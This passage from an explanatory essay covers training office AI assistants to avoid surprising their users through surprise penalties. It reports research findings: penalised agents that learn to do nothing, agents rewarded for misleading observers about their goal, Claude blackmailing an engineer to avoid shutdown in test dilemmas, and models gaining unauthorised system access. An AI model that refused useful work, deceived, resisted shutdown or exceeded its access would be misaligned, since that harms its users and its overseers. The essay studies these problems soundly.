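| 0.5 | 1/2, after a notice | 0.50 | −0.50 | moves the review |

In the last row, the assistant can make the same move under the stricter penalty because people have received a notice to expect it. The earlier surprise cost, k, was the same for every unrequested action. Here the penalty depends on what people knew, and it also applies to waiting, as it should when an assistant that has reported ten clashes ignores the eleventh.

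More generally, the assistant acts when

help > λ × log₂(probability of waiting / probability of acting).

With λ at 0.5 and help worth 1, the assistant acts if people gave the action a probability of more than 20%. If they gave it a probability of one in a thousand, the assistant acts only if the help is worth about 5, and it never does anything that people thought impossible, which is a problem in emergencies. A developer would probably want to cap the penalty so that an assistant with permission to stop a payment to a fraudster can still do so.

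### How the training can go wrong

An agent can avoid most penalties by doing nothing. Overman and Bayati prove that once λ is large enough, their agent always chooses the baseline. The surprise penalty can have the same result at a moderate λ, because people's expectations follow the agent's behaviour.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the assistant's chances to help vary evenly in value from 0 to 1, and people can't tell which chances are valuable, so they assign the same probability of help to each. If they begin at 25%, the assistant acts only when its help is worth more than 0.79, which is 21% of the time. People lower their estimate to 21%, and it then acts about 3% of the time. Once they notice that, it stops acting. If they had begun at 50%, it would have acted every time. The penalty therefore favours whatever people expected at the start, even if a different habit would serve them better.

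A developer can partly prevent this by setting Overman and Bayati's baseline to something other than silence. If the baseline is "mention the clash in the chat", a very cautious assistant still tells people about clashes. The developer also has to measure help separately, as in the forecasting test, or the decline in help will look like progress.

Training may also fit an agent to the wrong people's expectations. Zhang and colleagues trained the model for their block-building robot on 23 labelled problems, which they turned into about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. The renaming added no new opinions about what is normal. Everyone who judged the robot also knew its goal, as Marta does, but Aisha often doesn't.

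Suppose the annotators know the assistant's settings and give the move a probability of 1/2, while Aisha gives it 1/32. At λ = 0.5, the move is worth 0.5 in training, but −1.5 when scored with Aisha's surprise of 5 bits. Averaging her surprise with that of seven annotators gives 1.5 bits, so the move is still worth 0.25 and the assistant makes it. A developer who wants to protect outsiders could use the surprise of the most surprised person instead of the average. The assistant would then wait in this case, but one badly informed person could block a lot of useful help.

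An agent can reduce surprise by changing what people expect as well as by changing what it does. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) describes agents that influence an observer's beliefs through messages as well as actions. This is welcome when the messages give accurate notice. But in Miura and Zilberstein's earlier framework, a small change to the reward makes the agent deceptive, because it gets more reward when the observer believes it is pursuing a false goal. They also describe an agent that could keep picking up an awkward block just to show that it can.

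A vague notice is a more likely problem in an office than a lie. Suppose the assistant reviews ten meetings and moves one, and people had given each meeting a 1/8 chance of being moved. The meeting that moved adds 3 bits of surprise and the nine that didn't add 1.7 bits altogether, for a total of 4.7 bits. Suppose instead that the assistant first announces that it may move any meeting at any time, and people raise every estimate to 1/2. The surprise of the one move falls to 1 bit, but the total rises to 10 bits because people are now unsure about all ten meetings. Training will therefore reward the vague announcement if the developer counts only the actions the assistant takes, and discourage it if the developer also counts decisions to wait. A notice that names the one meeting, raising its probability to 7/8 and leaving the others at 1/8, brings the total down to 1.9 bits.

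Even when counted over every decision, the penalty almost disappears once people expect a nuisance, such as the meeting rooms reserved every Monday. Adding a side-effect penalty would help here, since it doesn't shrink as people get used to what the assistant does.

Updates can make what people have learned about an agent out of date, as Bansal's group found when a more accurate adviser made different mistakes from the old one. A developer could treat the old version's decisions as the expected plan in Zhang and colleagues' formula, so that the new version differs from them only when the benefit is large enough. This would also preserve some old mistakes, so the developer would have to decide which ones people have learned to work around and which ones just annoy them. The surprise penalty also needs new forecasts after each update.

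### Whether trained restraint carries over

These penalties shape behaviour in the situations that training covers. An office assistant will also face situations that nobody anticipated, where its restraint depends on how well the training generalises.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, with a much more serious kind of misbehaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. It acted unethically in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

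The most efficient dataset looked quite unlike the test. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, which matched the result from about 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios. Answer quality mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

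Another drawback of training directly on scenarios like the test was that the model scored better on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of calendar clashes in which it asks before moving anything. The assistant might then ask before moving meetings but still delete shared files without asking, and a test made of calendar clashes would not reveal this. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest adding examples in which the assistant explains who relies on what it could change, and conversations in which it advises people on changing other people's plans. The developer should then test the assistant on kinds of work that the training left out.

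The form of the training also matters. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, which hadn't taught them how to behave when they could use tools. When the researchers added tool descriptions to some chats, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools. A model that has learned in conversation to say "I would ask first" may therefore not ask when it can edit the calendar itself.

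Written principles can also affect what a model learns from examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models can learn different values from identical examples if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Such documents could help teach restraint, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. An assistant trained on a thousand examples of asking before moving a meeting could learn "ask before editing a calendar" or "ask before changing anything that others rely on". A document that states the second rule makes the model more likely to learn it. If the company publishes the document, Aisha can learn the rule too, though she would still have to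 guess what the assistant thinks others rely on.

OpenAI has found that the effects of training can carry over more broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations in which it was rewarded for fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. In one conversation, a user wants to brighten the lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit, but doing so requires a software update. The model recommends avoiding the update or, failing that, trying it on a few robots that are charging, with a way to reverse it. The new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of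 the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. Even when the added conversations were only about health, the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health.

This is encouraging for training restraint, because the warehouse conversation rewards much the same caution an assistant needs before changing a calendar. But the evaluations measure behaviors such as deception and cheating on tasks. An honest, careful assistant could still move Aisha's meeting because it believed this would help her.

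Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update was written in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Anthropic had been using that study's methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carries over and some doesn't. But given Lindsey's account, it isn't safe to assume that a company has found training that carries over.

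Recent incidents raise the same concern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and in three cases a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic still attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Trained restraint is most likely to fail in cases like these, when an agent is close to finishing a task and a limit blocks it.

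Developers may also find it harder to check why an agent held back. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. If an assistant asks before moving a meeting, its written reasoning may not show whether it considered Aisha or just recognised a familiar kind of test. Developers can learn more by watching what the assistant does on unfamiliar tasks, and they should do so again whenever it gains a new tool.

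Unlike permissions, training can make an assistant more likely to ask in situations that no rule covers. But if Marta wants to promise Aisha that the assistant will never move client meetings, she should remove its permission to move them.
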